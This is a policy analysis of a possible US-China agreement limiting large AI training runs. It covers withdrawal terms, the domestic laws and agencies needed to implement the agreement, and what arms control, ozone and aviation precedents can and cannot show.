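The US-China draft by Scher and colleagues makes leaving very hard. It uses the familiar wording about extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing country must remove all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. Removed clusters would go to sites under control approved by the agreement's council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls this process "orderly withdrawal". Afterwards, the country could still face Protective Actions, including military force, if it tried to develop superintelligence.

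Scher and colleagues argue that one country's departure could restart the race. Requiring the departing country to give up its chips first might make an attack on it unnecessary. They acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in past treaties.

A superpower might refuse to join an agreement that it could leave only by giving up its AI industry. The limit of 16 H100 chips per unmonitored cluster would cover practically every commercial AI data centre. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 such chips at about $500,000, so a country with a million of them would lose hardware worth about $31 billion, along with the services that ran on it.

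A member that wanted to leave would have a strong reason to skip the withdrawal procedure, because announcing its exit would start a year of dismantling, while leaving suddenly would let it keep its chips at home. The clause could therefore deprive the remaining members of the warning that the notice period is meant to provide. The council's role is also awkward when the United States and China are its only members. Article XV does not specify whether the departing country keeps its vote on where its own chips go.

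Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a former member. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and the United States and China can each veto Council measures against themselves.

Scher and colleagues mention three optional ways that hardware could make the terms easier to enforce: switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize them. The switches would be especially dangerous in a crisis, because either government might fear that the other was about to use them. Expiring licences would allow more time to negotiate, but they would require new chips and a licensing system that both countries trusted.

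### Exit terms for the example agreement

The example agreement is much less restrictive than MIRI's, so it does not need to disarm a country that leaves. Its terms could be:

- **Notice.** A government gives 12 months' notice and publishes its reasons.
- **Monitoring.** Declarations and inspections continue throughout the year. Each country may make twice its usual number of visits, and inspectors count the chips again in the final month.
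- **Suspension.** A government may stop sharing routine records for up to 30 days while it discusses a complaint, but must keep declaring large runs.
- **Separate commitments.** The incident channel and a basic promise to announce the largest runs sit in their own agreement, so they survive if the inspections end.
- **Records.** The secretariat returns detailed company records to the country they came from, and both governments watch it delete the copies.

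Secrecy duties should continue after the agreement ends. Some investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after termination, and the two governments could protect company information for a similar period. Former inspectors would still know what they had seen, so each country would also need laws to punish them for revealing it.

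## What must change inside governments?

Private companies own most of the chips that an AI agreement would cover, so the American and Chinese governments would need domestic laws and offices to carry it out. Neither government has an office that collects advance notice of large training runs or a law that lets a joint inspection team into a data centre.

Older arms control agreements have given governments six main jobs at home:

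- Pass laws that bind companies and individuals.
- Name a national authority, the office responsible for carrying out the agreement.
- Collect declarations and send them to the verification body.
- Host foreign inspectors.
- Check that the state's own programmes comply.
- Judge whether the other parties are complying.

Many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack the basic laws it requires, 28 years after it took effect. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 166 of 193 members had some implementing law in July 2025, but only 130 had laws covering the basics, which include bans on prohibited activities, penalties, and controls on trade in listed chemicals. That was up from 118 in 2021 (OPCW, 2021). At that rate of three more a year, the other 63 would need about 21 years.

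Naming an office is easier, and 192 OPCW members have done it. But some of these offices have trouble finding out what laws their own country has. A few members blamed staff turnover, poor record keeping and a shortage of experts. Of the 27 members with no law on record, only nine answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025.

The United States and China have far more officials and money than most of these countries, but the American record shows that these resources do not guarantee quick action.

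### Building the On-Site Inspection Agency

When Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the US government had no agency to carry out the treaty's inspections. According to FAS, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose to create one rather than give the job to the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body that already had managers and a supply system.

Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, and the Pentagon formally established it 11 days later. The first 40 staff arrived on 8 February, according to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997). Several had served in missile units or as military attachés in Moscow, and many of the enlisted staff were Russian linguists. The agency had a budget of more than $120 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), but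 it was still short of people. FAS's *Setting Up An Agency* describes staff working 60 to 70 hours a week that spring, while a naval officer pressed the armed services to release more specialists.

The agency inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones. Moscow had to set up a matching office, a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center under the Soviet defence ministry, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

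New treaties then multiplied the work. The agency had 241 staff at the end of 1990, 517 a year later and more than 840 by the end of 1996. Much of the growth in 1991 came from a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, because the treaty required many inspections and had six official languages. The U.S. Congress warned that arms control agreements might soon need more people with the right technical and language skills than the government had, and it wanted the agency to keep a database of qualified people.

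The agency that carried out INF inspections could borrow most of its early staff from the armed forces, which already employed missile specialists and Russian speakers. Governments have fewer engineers who have run a large AI cluster, so an AI agency would have to recruit from companies or train its own people. It would need more time to prepare than the INF inspectors had.

### Agreeing in Washington first

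Before American officials could raise a question with Moscow, they had to agree among themselves. In the 1970s, the working group that advised the president on Soviet compliance was part of the National Security Council, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978).

The White House also had to approve instructions for the American commissioner in Geneva. In April 1974 the commissioner had been in session for more than two weeks without any. One open question was how thoroughly the Soviet Union had to dismantle its obsolete missile sites. The CIA, the State Department and the arms control agency were willing to let it keep some underground control bunkers, but Pentagon staff preferred to have them destroyed. Memos released with the National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission,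 Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974) called the wait "something of an embarrassment" and the issues "not terribly contentious". Henry Kissinger signed the instructions on 18 April.

A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete almost half of a 10^26 FLOP training run in two weeks. American and Chinese officials would therefore need standing instructions that let them ask questions, share agreed evidence and request a visit without waiting for a new decision.

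Agreeing on definitions can take even longer. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that American agencies had struggled to agree on which future aircraft should count as heavy bombers, before the United States had even tried to negotiate the criteria with the Soviet Union. Defining "covered chips" could cause the same trouble, because the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the national laboratories would each want a definition that suits its own work.

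The Pentagon also reviews its own programmes. Managers must get clearance before any test or purchase that could raise a treaty question, and review groups examine the plans. These reviews can change what engineers do, as when the missile defence test was redesigned to miss its target. However, the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapons. Under the example agreement, both militaries would need a similar review for training runs on their own clusters, ideally including someone from outside the military.

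The last job is to judge whether other countries are complying. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a yearly assessment of every member. The *Condition 10(C) Report* must certify which countries comply, describe the problems with the rest, and list any steps the United States has taken, such as starting a challenge inspection. The United States has never started one. But several agencies have to agree on an assessment every year, and a similar report on China's AI declarations would give American officials regular practice at judging compliance.

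### The chemical convention comes home

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Its first declarations on the chemical industry were due within months, but preparing them took three years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-1997 | First industry declarations due |
| October 1998 | Implementing law |
| June 1999 | President Clinton orders agencies to write regulations |
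| December 1999 | Final regulations |
| April 2000 | Planned date for the first industry declarations |
| May 2000 | Planned start of industry inspections |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* attributes much of the delay to wrangling between agencies. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999 but had to move some of those inspections to other countries, whose governments resented that their companies were getting extra visits while American companies got none.

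The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which the U.S. Congress passed that October, made the State Department the national authority. It also gave companies many protections:

- **Consent.** An owner can refuse an inspection for any reason. The government must then ask a judge for a warrant.
- **Escorts.** An FBI agent accompanies every team. Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so a treaty visit is less likely to turn into a search for other offences.
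- **Secrets.** Inspectors may not see prices, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. Samples may not leave the country for analysis.
- **Compensation.** If a company produces initial evidence that an inspector leaked its secrets, the government has to disprove the claim.
- **Refusal.** The president may block an inspection that could threaten national security.

Most of these protections would also suit data centres, but the president's power to refuse a challenge inspection would not, because the convention does not let members refuse one. If Congress put the same clause into an AI law, China could adopt one of its own, and either government could then close its most suspicious site to inspectors.

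Warrants are a smaller problem, but they take time. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly approve the warrant once officials show that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it properly. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A judge might not accept a single alarm with a 27% chance of being right as sufficient evidence, but would probably accept two independent checks that raised the chance to 87%. A secret tip from Chinese intelligence would be harder to present in an American court. If the judge took two days, a run on 100,000 chips would advance by another 7%.

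Courts can also narrow the laws that implement a treaty, sometimes years later. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who spread chemicals on a romantic rival's door handles and letterbox. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover ordinary local crimes. An AI law would need clear wording on which companies and which computation it covers.

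When the U.S. Commerce Department (1999) finally issued its regulations, it did not have enough staff to carry them out. It planned to host only one inspection team at a time and to leave at least a week between industry visits. If each visit lasted five days, those limits would allow about five visits in the 60-day window suggested for first inspections under the example agreement. Soviet teams visited 31 American sites in a 60-day window in 1988.

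The Commerce Department still does this work. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has a Treaty Compliance Division that handles chemical declarations and inspections. Other countries also have established routines. British officials collect figures from industry and send the OPCW a report on each year within 90 days of its end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Plans for the most dangerous chemicals are due at least 90 days before the year begins.

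### What Washington can do about AI now

The US government has already tried to collect much of the information the example agreement needs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 operations, safety test results and the location of very large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office (Loesel, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, 2026).

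Biden's order would have left gaps in any case, because it covered only clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips assumed here. The owner of a 10,000-chip cluster would not have had to report its location, although the cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 289 days.

In June 2026 the government instead used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a move that the Brennan Center (2026) calls chaotic. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI, also under government pressure, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

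Trump had signed an executive order on AI earlier that month. The order required security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to fall under the new framework. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

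Critics objected to the lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing system and suggests the government may have been pursuing a feud with Anthropic. The episode showed that officials could get a leading company to withdraw a model quickly. But they acted against finished models, and no federal law clearly lets them stop a training run in the United States. A secret standard would also be a poor basis for a deal, because China could not tell whether Washington was applying it to American companies.

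The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more orderly but voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

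The auditors could help a joint secretariat, since they would already know a company's systems and might be able to confirm its training records. But the companies hire them, and Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out huge amounts of computing power, did not sign the accord.

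Another new source of information is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using American chips outside China. Licence applications could show the department where some of that computing takes place, but they won't show how many chips are inside China or how American companies use their own.

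### What Beijing can do

Chinese regulators have more formal power over AI services, though they use it mainly around release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which in practice works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. The rules focus on the content that services generate, and they exempt models not offered to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for internal use without filing anything under these rules.

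Several other offices have some of the relevant information. The industry ministry licenses commercial data centres, and the state planning agency reviews the energy use of large projects. Rules from 2018 let police enter data centres to check network security and copy records. None of these offices is responsible for counting training operations.

Sharing the information would also require a legal change. China's 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese company would want explicit permission before sending records to a secretariat with a half-American staff.

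China could coordinate its work on an AI agreement as it does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a joint meeting of ministries that oversees the convention, supported by local arrangements. A similar meeting for AI could bring together most of the eight bodies the Asia Society identified, but one of them would need the authority to answer an American query within days.

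The table compares the powers the two governments have now with what the example agreement would require.

| Job | Washington now | Beijing now | Missing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate covered chips | Commerce Department sees exports; sellers and cloud companies know more | Ministries see large data centres | A duty to report chips at home |
| Get notice of training | No federal office | Regulators see public services around launch | Notice before training starts |
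| Enter a data centre | Police with a warrant | Police checking network security | Entry for a joint team |
| Stop a training run | No clear power | Several agencies, if leaders agree | A written order that takes effect within hours |
| Judge the other country | State Department and intelligence agencies | Foreign ministry, security services and army | A deadline for reaching a view |

Both governments can act suddenly when their leaders want them to. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, after its founder criticised them. But an agreement depends more on routine enforcement, when no leader is paying attention and an official has to tell an important company that its records are late.

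### Who would resist?

The Bureau of Industry and Security is the obvious American office to collect chip declarations, as it already handles export licences and chemical declarations. But it also runs the controls meant to slow China's AI industry. Chinese companies would suspect that anything they told the secretariat would reach the bureau and help it find smuggled chips. The bureau's officials might resent an agreement that required them to ignore such evidence. A separate office with its own secrecy rules would be easier for China to trust, though it would take longer to set up.

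Intelligence agencies and armed forces would resist inspections for a different reason, which is that some of their own AI work may run in commercial data centres alongside that of ordinary customers. A security agency could object to inspectors visiting a data centre because a single customer there is secret. Governments could reduce the problem by moving such work to separate buildings before the first inspections.

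Companies would worry most about trade secrets. In a 1993 study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention could expose valuable secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. American chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention. From April 2000, member countries had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members, so American exporters would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. An AI agreement could create a similar incentive by making chip sales or cloud contracts easier for companies whose records were in order.

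American companies might also go to court. Lawyers have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software or the development of language models, although it clearly protects published research. A law that only required notice of large training runs would be easier to defend than one that required permission.

In China, local governments might resist, since they value AI companies and data centres for the investment and prestige they bring. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI authority would likewise need staff who reported directly to the central government.

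### Keeping the experts

Governments can lose expertise even when an agreement survives. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an independent body founded in 1961, merged into the State Department on 1 April 1999. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee handling the Chemical Weapons Convention, had pressed for the merger, and Clinton announced it days before the Senate voted on the convention. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* shows that Congress passed the merger and the law implementing the convention in the same 1998 act.

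When the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency merged into the State Department in April 1999, supporters expected arms control to have more influence inside a large department. Opponents feared that diplomats would soften findings that might offend other governments, and that presidents would lose an independent adviser. Six months earlier, the Pentagon had merged the On-Site Inspection Agency into a new Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Both agencies' work continued, but arms control now had to compete with other priorities for staff and money. Congress had already closed its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

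Even a busy inspectorate can take on other work. In February 1992 the On-Site Inspection Agency sent 38 people to help distribute more than 2,200 tons of food and medicine in the former Soviet republics, because it had so many Russian speakers. The work kept their skills in use between inspections. AI inspectors could similarly spend quiet months testing models or investigating incidents for their own governments, as long as they did not use what they learned from the other country's records.

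### Laws for the example agreement

Each government could pass one law that created a national authority and gave it these powers:

- **Notice.** Companies report covered chips every quarter and large training runs before they start.
- **Entry.** Routine visits need the owner's consent or a simple warrant. In the United States, a judge with security clearance is on call for disputed ones.
- **Stopping a run.** The authority can order a pause within hours. A court or senior panel reviews the order within a week, and an innocent company gets compensation.
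- **Separation.** Officials may not use declarations to enforce export controls or tax law.
- **Security refusals.** If a government keeps inspectors out to protect a military secret, the disputed chips stay off until both countries agree on another way to check them.
- **Staff.** The authority has its own budget for several years at a time and publishes a yearly report on its work.

Congress would be the most likely source of delay. China's cabinet can issue many regulations itself, while the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention took 18 months after ratification and the regulations took another 14. If the AI agreement took effect before Congress had acted, Chinese companies could face inspections while American ones waited for the rules. Congress could avoid this by voting on the implementing law at the same time as the agreement.

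## How much can the arms control record tell us about AI?

Governments have signed well over a hundred arms control agreements, but few resemble an AI deal. Two research teams have used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to measure how closely those agreements let governments check on each other.

### Two attempts to measure oversight

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

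- **Verified compliance.** An independent body can confirm what governments report.
- **Demonstrated compliance.** Governments report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation.** Parties can raise concerns, but nothing binding follows.
- **No oversight.** The agreement contains none of these.

The largest group of agreements, nearly 40%, has no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, the 2000s none and the 2010s two.

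The 40% figure gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not mean that 40% of weapons go unchecked. The top category, independent inspection, is also broader than its name suggests. Tefera and colleagues list SALT, the INF Treaty and START as examples, but SALT relied on each country's own satellites, and the INF Treaty and START relied on the parties' own inspectors. The zero for the 2000s is doubtful too, since a 2006 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Central Asia requires its members to accept IAEA inspections.

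In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues score the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They combine six variables and give more weight to the ones they think bear most directly on checking weapons.

| Variable | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | How many ways there are to check compliance | 2.0 |
| Access depth | How much inspectors may see | 2.0 |
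| Automatic triggers | Whether a government can delay or refuse an inspection | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Inspector independence | Whether inspectors work for the parties or an outside body | Lower |
| National technical means | What the agreement provides about satellites and similar tools | Lower |

A weighted score assumes that strength on one variable can make up for weakness on another. A treaty with many shallow checks can therefore match one with a few deep checks, though the second may be much harder to cheat. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers enter any station at any time, yet it scores slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The score also gives little weight to independence, which favours two-party treaties because their inspectors nearly always work for the parties.

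Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. But there are many exceptions, and Miars and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explain them better than the weapon's danger does.

Both studies came from the same two-day event as Andersson Sundén and colleagues' comparison of inspectors. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, more than 20 teams took part, and the centre published a selection of the results. When that many teams search the same data, some will find striking patterns by chance.

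### Why did the best-verified treaties end?

| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 after its full 15-year term |
| New START | 56.8 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | Collapsed after the United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 | In force without the United States and Russia |
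| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force since 1975 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force since 1961 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | In force since 1972 |

The four agreements with the highest scores have ended, and the three with the lowest are still in force. Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), likewise finds that agreements without verification tend to last longer, and suggests that there may be an ideal amount of verification.

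Treaties with inspections may end sooner for reasons other than the inspections. Governments demand strong verification when they distrust each other and the weapons matter, and such agreements would be fragile with or without inspections. The Seabed Treaty was easier to keep because it bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, where hardly any government wanted to put them.

How long an agreement lasts is also a poor measure of its success. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force while the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret weapons programme, whereas START I achieved its aims and expired on schedule. The score measures an agreement's written terms, not whether governments will keep wanting the agreement, which no inspection rule can ensure.

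### What the record cannot show

The arms control record contains few cases, and they are not independent. The same two governments negotiated the three highest-scoring treaties, and each treaty built on earlier work. Even if a design failed a third of the time, four agreements of that design would all survive by luck about 20% of the time.

A harder problem is that governments choose which agreements to join. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) focuses on this selection effect in its reply to scholars who thought violators mostly need help complying. Suppose 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in a certain weapon. All 80 sign a ban on it, and so do two of the other 20, which plan to cheat. The compliance rate is 80 out of 82, or 98%, although the ban has changed nobody's behaviour.

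The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with varying results. Researchers will learn little from averages over a handful of US-Soviet deals if they cannot agree about a treaty with about 190 members and half a century of data.

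The evidence that a treaty changed behaviour is stronger when states gave up something valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 working missiles under the INF Treaty, which they probably would not have done so quickly without it. But Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to cut military spending, so the treaty may not have been the only cause.

Undetected cheating also distorts the record. A researcher who assessed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 could easily have called it a success. Treaties with inspectors may look worse than they are, because inspectors look for violations and record them.

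### Can inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI?

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), offer a more useful way to compare technologies. They examine 24 that countries have used to arm themselves, and consider how easily an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

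| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited or no inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections were possible because nuclear technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or ships. By contrast, the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections to enforce a ban on anti-satellite weapons could disclose information that created "an unacceptable risk".

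Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" as drones and cyber weapons, and expect insurmountable problems in controlling it. They suggest that governments restrict the use of such technologies instead of their possession. A ban on AI attacks against power grids, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But other countries could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

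Their theory fits the history well, though they classified the technologies knowing which ones had produced treaties. It also applies most strongly to a ban on military AI. The example agreement instead covers every training run above its threshold, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for civilian or military use. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Cold War negotiators took a similar approach in several treaties, limiting whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

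This makes the example agreement more like arms control for warships and aircraft, where the main difficulty was protecting other secrets. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training a model from ordinary use of it.

### Companies, copies and speed

Lessons from inspecting missile bases apply less well to AI because AI is privately owned, whereas the government that signed a missile treaty owned everything the inspectors came to see. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead the development of AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that commercial competition would drive AI forward even if governments ended the military competition, and vice versa. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better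 guide on this point because its inspectors also visit private companies.

Lessons from disarmament apply less well to AI because software can be copied. A destroyed missile can't be used again, but Lamberth and Scharre note that a country could change its software as soon as inspectors left. Continuous monitoring could reveal the change, but a routine update just before a conflict might then look like a violation.

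Measurement is also harder for AI than for missiles. INF inspectors used radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Ansari points out that chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find smuggled ones. The example agreement avoids part of this problem by counting chips and operations.

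Rapid change weakens the case for precise technical rules. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas delivered by projectiles. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the ban's wording technically allowed. A later ban on blinding lasers avoided this kind of loophole by prohibiting weapons designed to blind people, whatever the laser's power, although a weapon's purpose is harder to verify than a numerical limit.

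Speed also affects how long an agreement can deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's progress. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret restart would achieve more each month, and after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

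In the model, the pause is worth its monitoring costs only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating. The leader's response time falls to that threshold after almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. The figures still show a gap in the historical record, because the INF Treaty did not become quicker to break each month it was in force. Its 31-year life is therefore weak evidence of how long an AI pause could last.

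### What if a lead becomes permanent?

Most of the successful nuclear treaties were made when Washington and Moscow could destroy each other. Neither could expect to win the race, so both gained from limiting it. Daley warns that countries may not have this reason for restraint with AI if one of them can turn a temporary lead into a lasting monopoly.

The closest nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would take control of all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an analysis that concludes the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. But the American monopoly lasted only until 1949. A country that is ahead can overestimate how long its lead will last and turn down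 a bargain it later wants.

Evenly matched rivals may find it easier to agree on terms, but each has less time to react if the other cheats. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The value of AI is a further obstacle to strict limits on it. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments gave up chemical weapons far more readily than nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are much more destructive. This lesson probably does apply to AI.

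### The case against AI treaties

Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer set out the sceptical case in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025). Nuclear treaties had a clear aim, they argue, while countries cannot agree on what "safe" or "fair" AI means. Inspectors would need deep access to models and data, which governments and companies are unlikely to grant. They also argue that countries break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that if the United States accepted limits, its rivals could catch up with or overtake it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records a similar complaint about arms control in general, that it does little to restrain adversaries and too much to restrain American forces.

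The possibility of a permanent lead makes this argument much stronger. New START could still work if inspectors missed a few extra warheads, but if a single hidden training run could decide the competition, catching nine violations out of ten would not be enough. A free press, independent courts and employees who can speak out might also make cheating harder to hide in the United States than in China, so the same rules could constrain the United States more.

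Some of these objections are weaker against the example agreement. Counting operations does not require a shared idea of fairness, and declaring a run does not stop anyone from staying ahead. Sceptics also have to compare an imperfect agreement with having none, since China can already train models in secret. Washington has to judge whether it would learn more from Chinese declarations than it gave away in its own, which can't be settled from the arms control record.

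### Procedures may travel further than strategy

Daley calls the analogy between AI and arms control "methodological, not strategic". On this view, history cannot show that the United States and China will want an AI agreement, but it does provide tested ways to carry one out. Inspectors can choose sites at random, governments can ask questions in private, and host countries can cover anything irrelevant to the inspection. These procedures were designed to deal with distrust, so they do not depend on the properties of uranium.

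Procedures have another advantage as evidence because engineers can test them in advance, which is harder to do with motives. A trial on a rented cluster would show more about whether inspectors can measure a training run than another study of START I would.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the ways they use that history do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts, examples of failure, and ambitious proposals that might otherwise seem absurd. Learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. But the review included only works that sought such lessons, so their number is not evidence that the analogy is sound.

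The skills behind the procedures can also disappear. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, warns in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that future negotiators may be less capable if arms control remains stalled.

Tefera and colleagues recommend negotiating over AI the way governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions. In 2007, governments frustrated by the need for consensus at the UN began separate talks. They agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society groups. 111 countries backed the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. This approach could spread a norm against certain military uses of AI. It would do little for the example agreement, which needs two of the countries that stayed out of the ban.

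### What ozone and aviation add

Limits on AI would require countries to give up economic benefits, as environmental agreements do and weapons treaties usually do not. Finke observes that AI combines this economic sacrifice with a risk of extinction, as with nuclear and biological weapons. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a commercial reason to join. Industry also had substitutes for many of the chemicals, whereas AI laboratories have no substitute for computation that would make a limit on training similarly cheap.

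The ozone case also shows the importance of evidence that anyone can collect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The gas had drifted across borders, so no inspector had to enter a factory. A training run leaves no such trace in the air, so an AI agreement needs more cooperation from the suspected country.

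Aviation offers a model for handling accidents. Under the rules of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. Investigators try to prevent another crash and do not assign blame. The US-China incident channel could adopt the same principle, though an AI company has more reason to hide a failure that reveals how its best model works.

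Aviation regulators also rely on one another's safety certificates, but they can stop doing so. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. China could do this because it controls its own airspace, and it didn't need a treaty vote or proof of an American violation. Governments could likewise refuse to let an AI model operate in their markets until its developer had supplied agreed safety records. That would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it would not apply to a model that a government trained in secret and never offered for sale.
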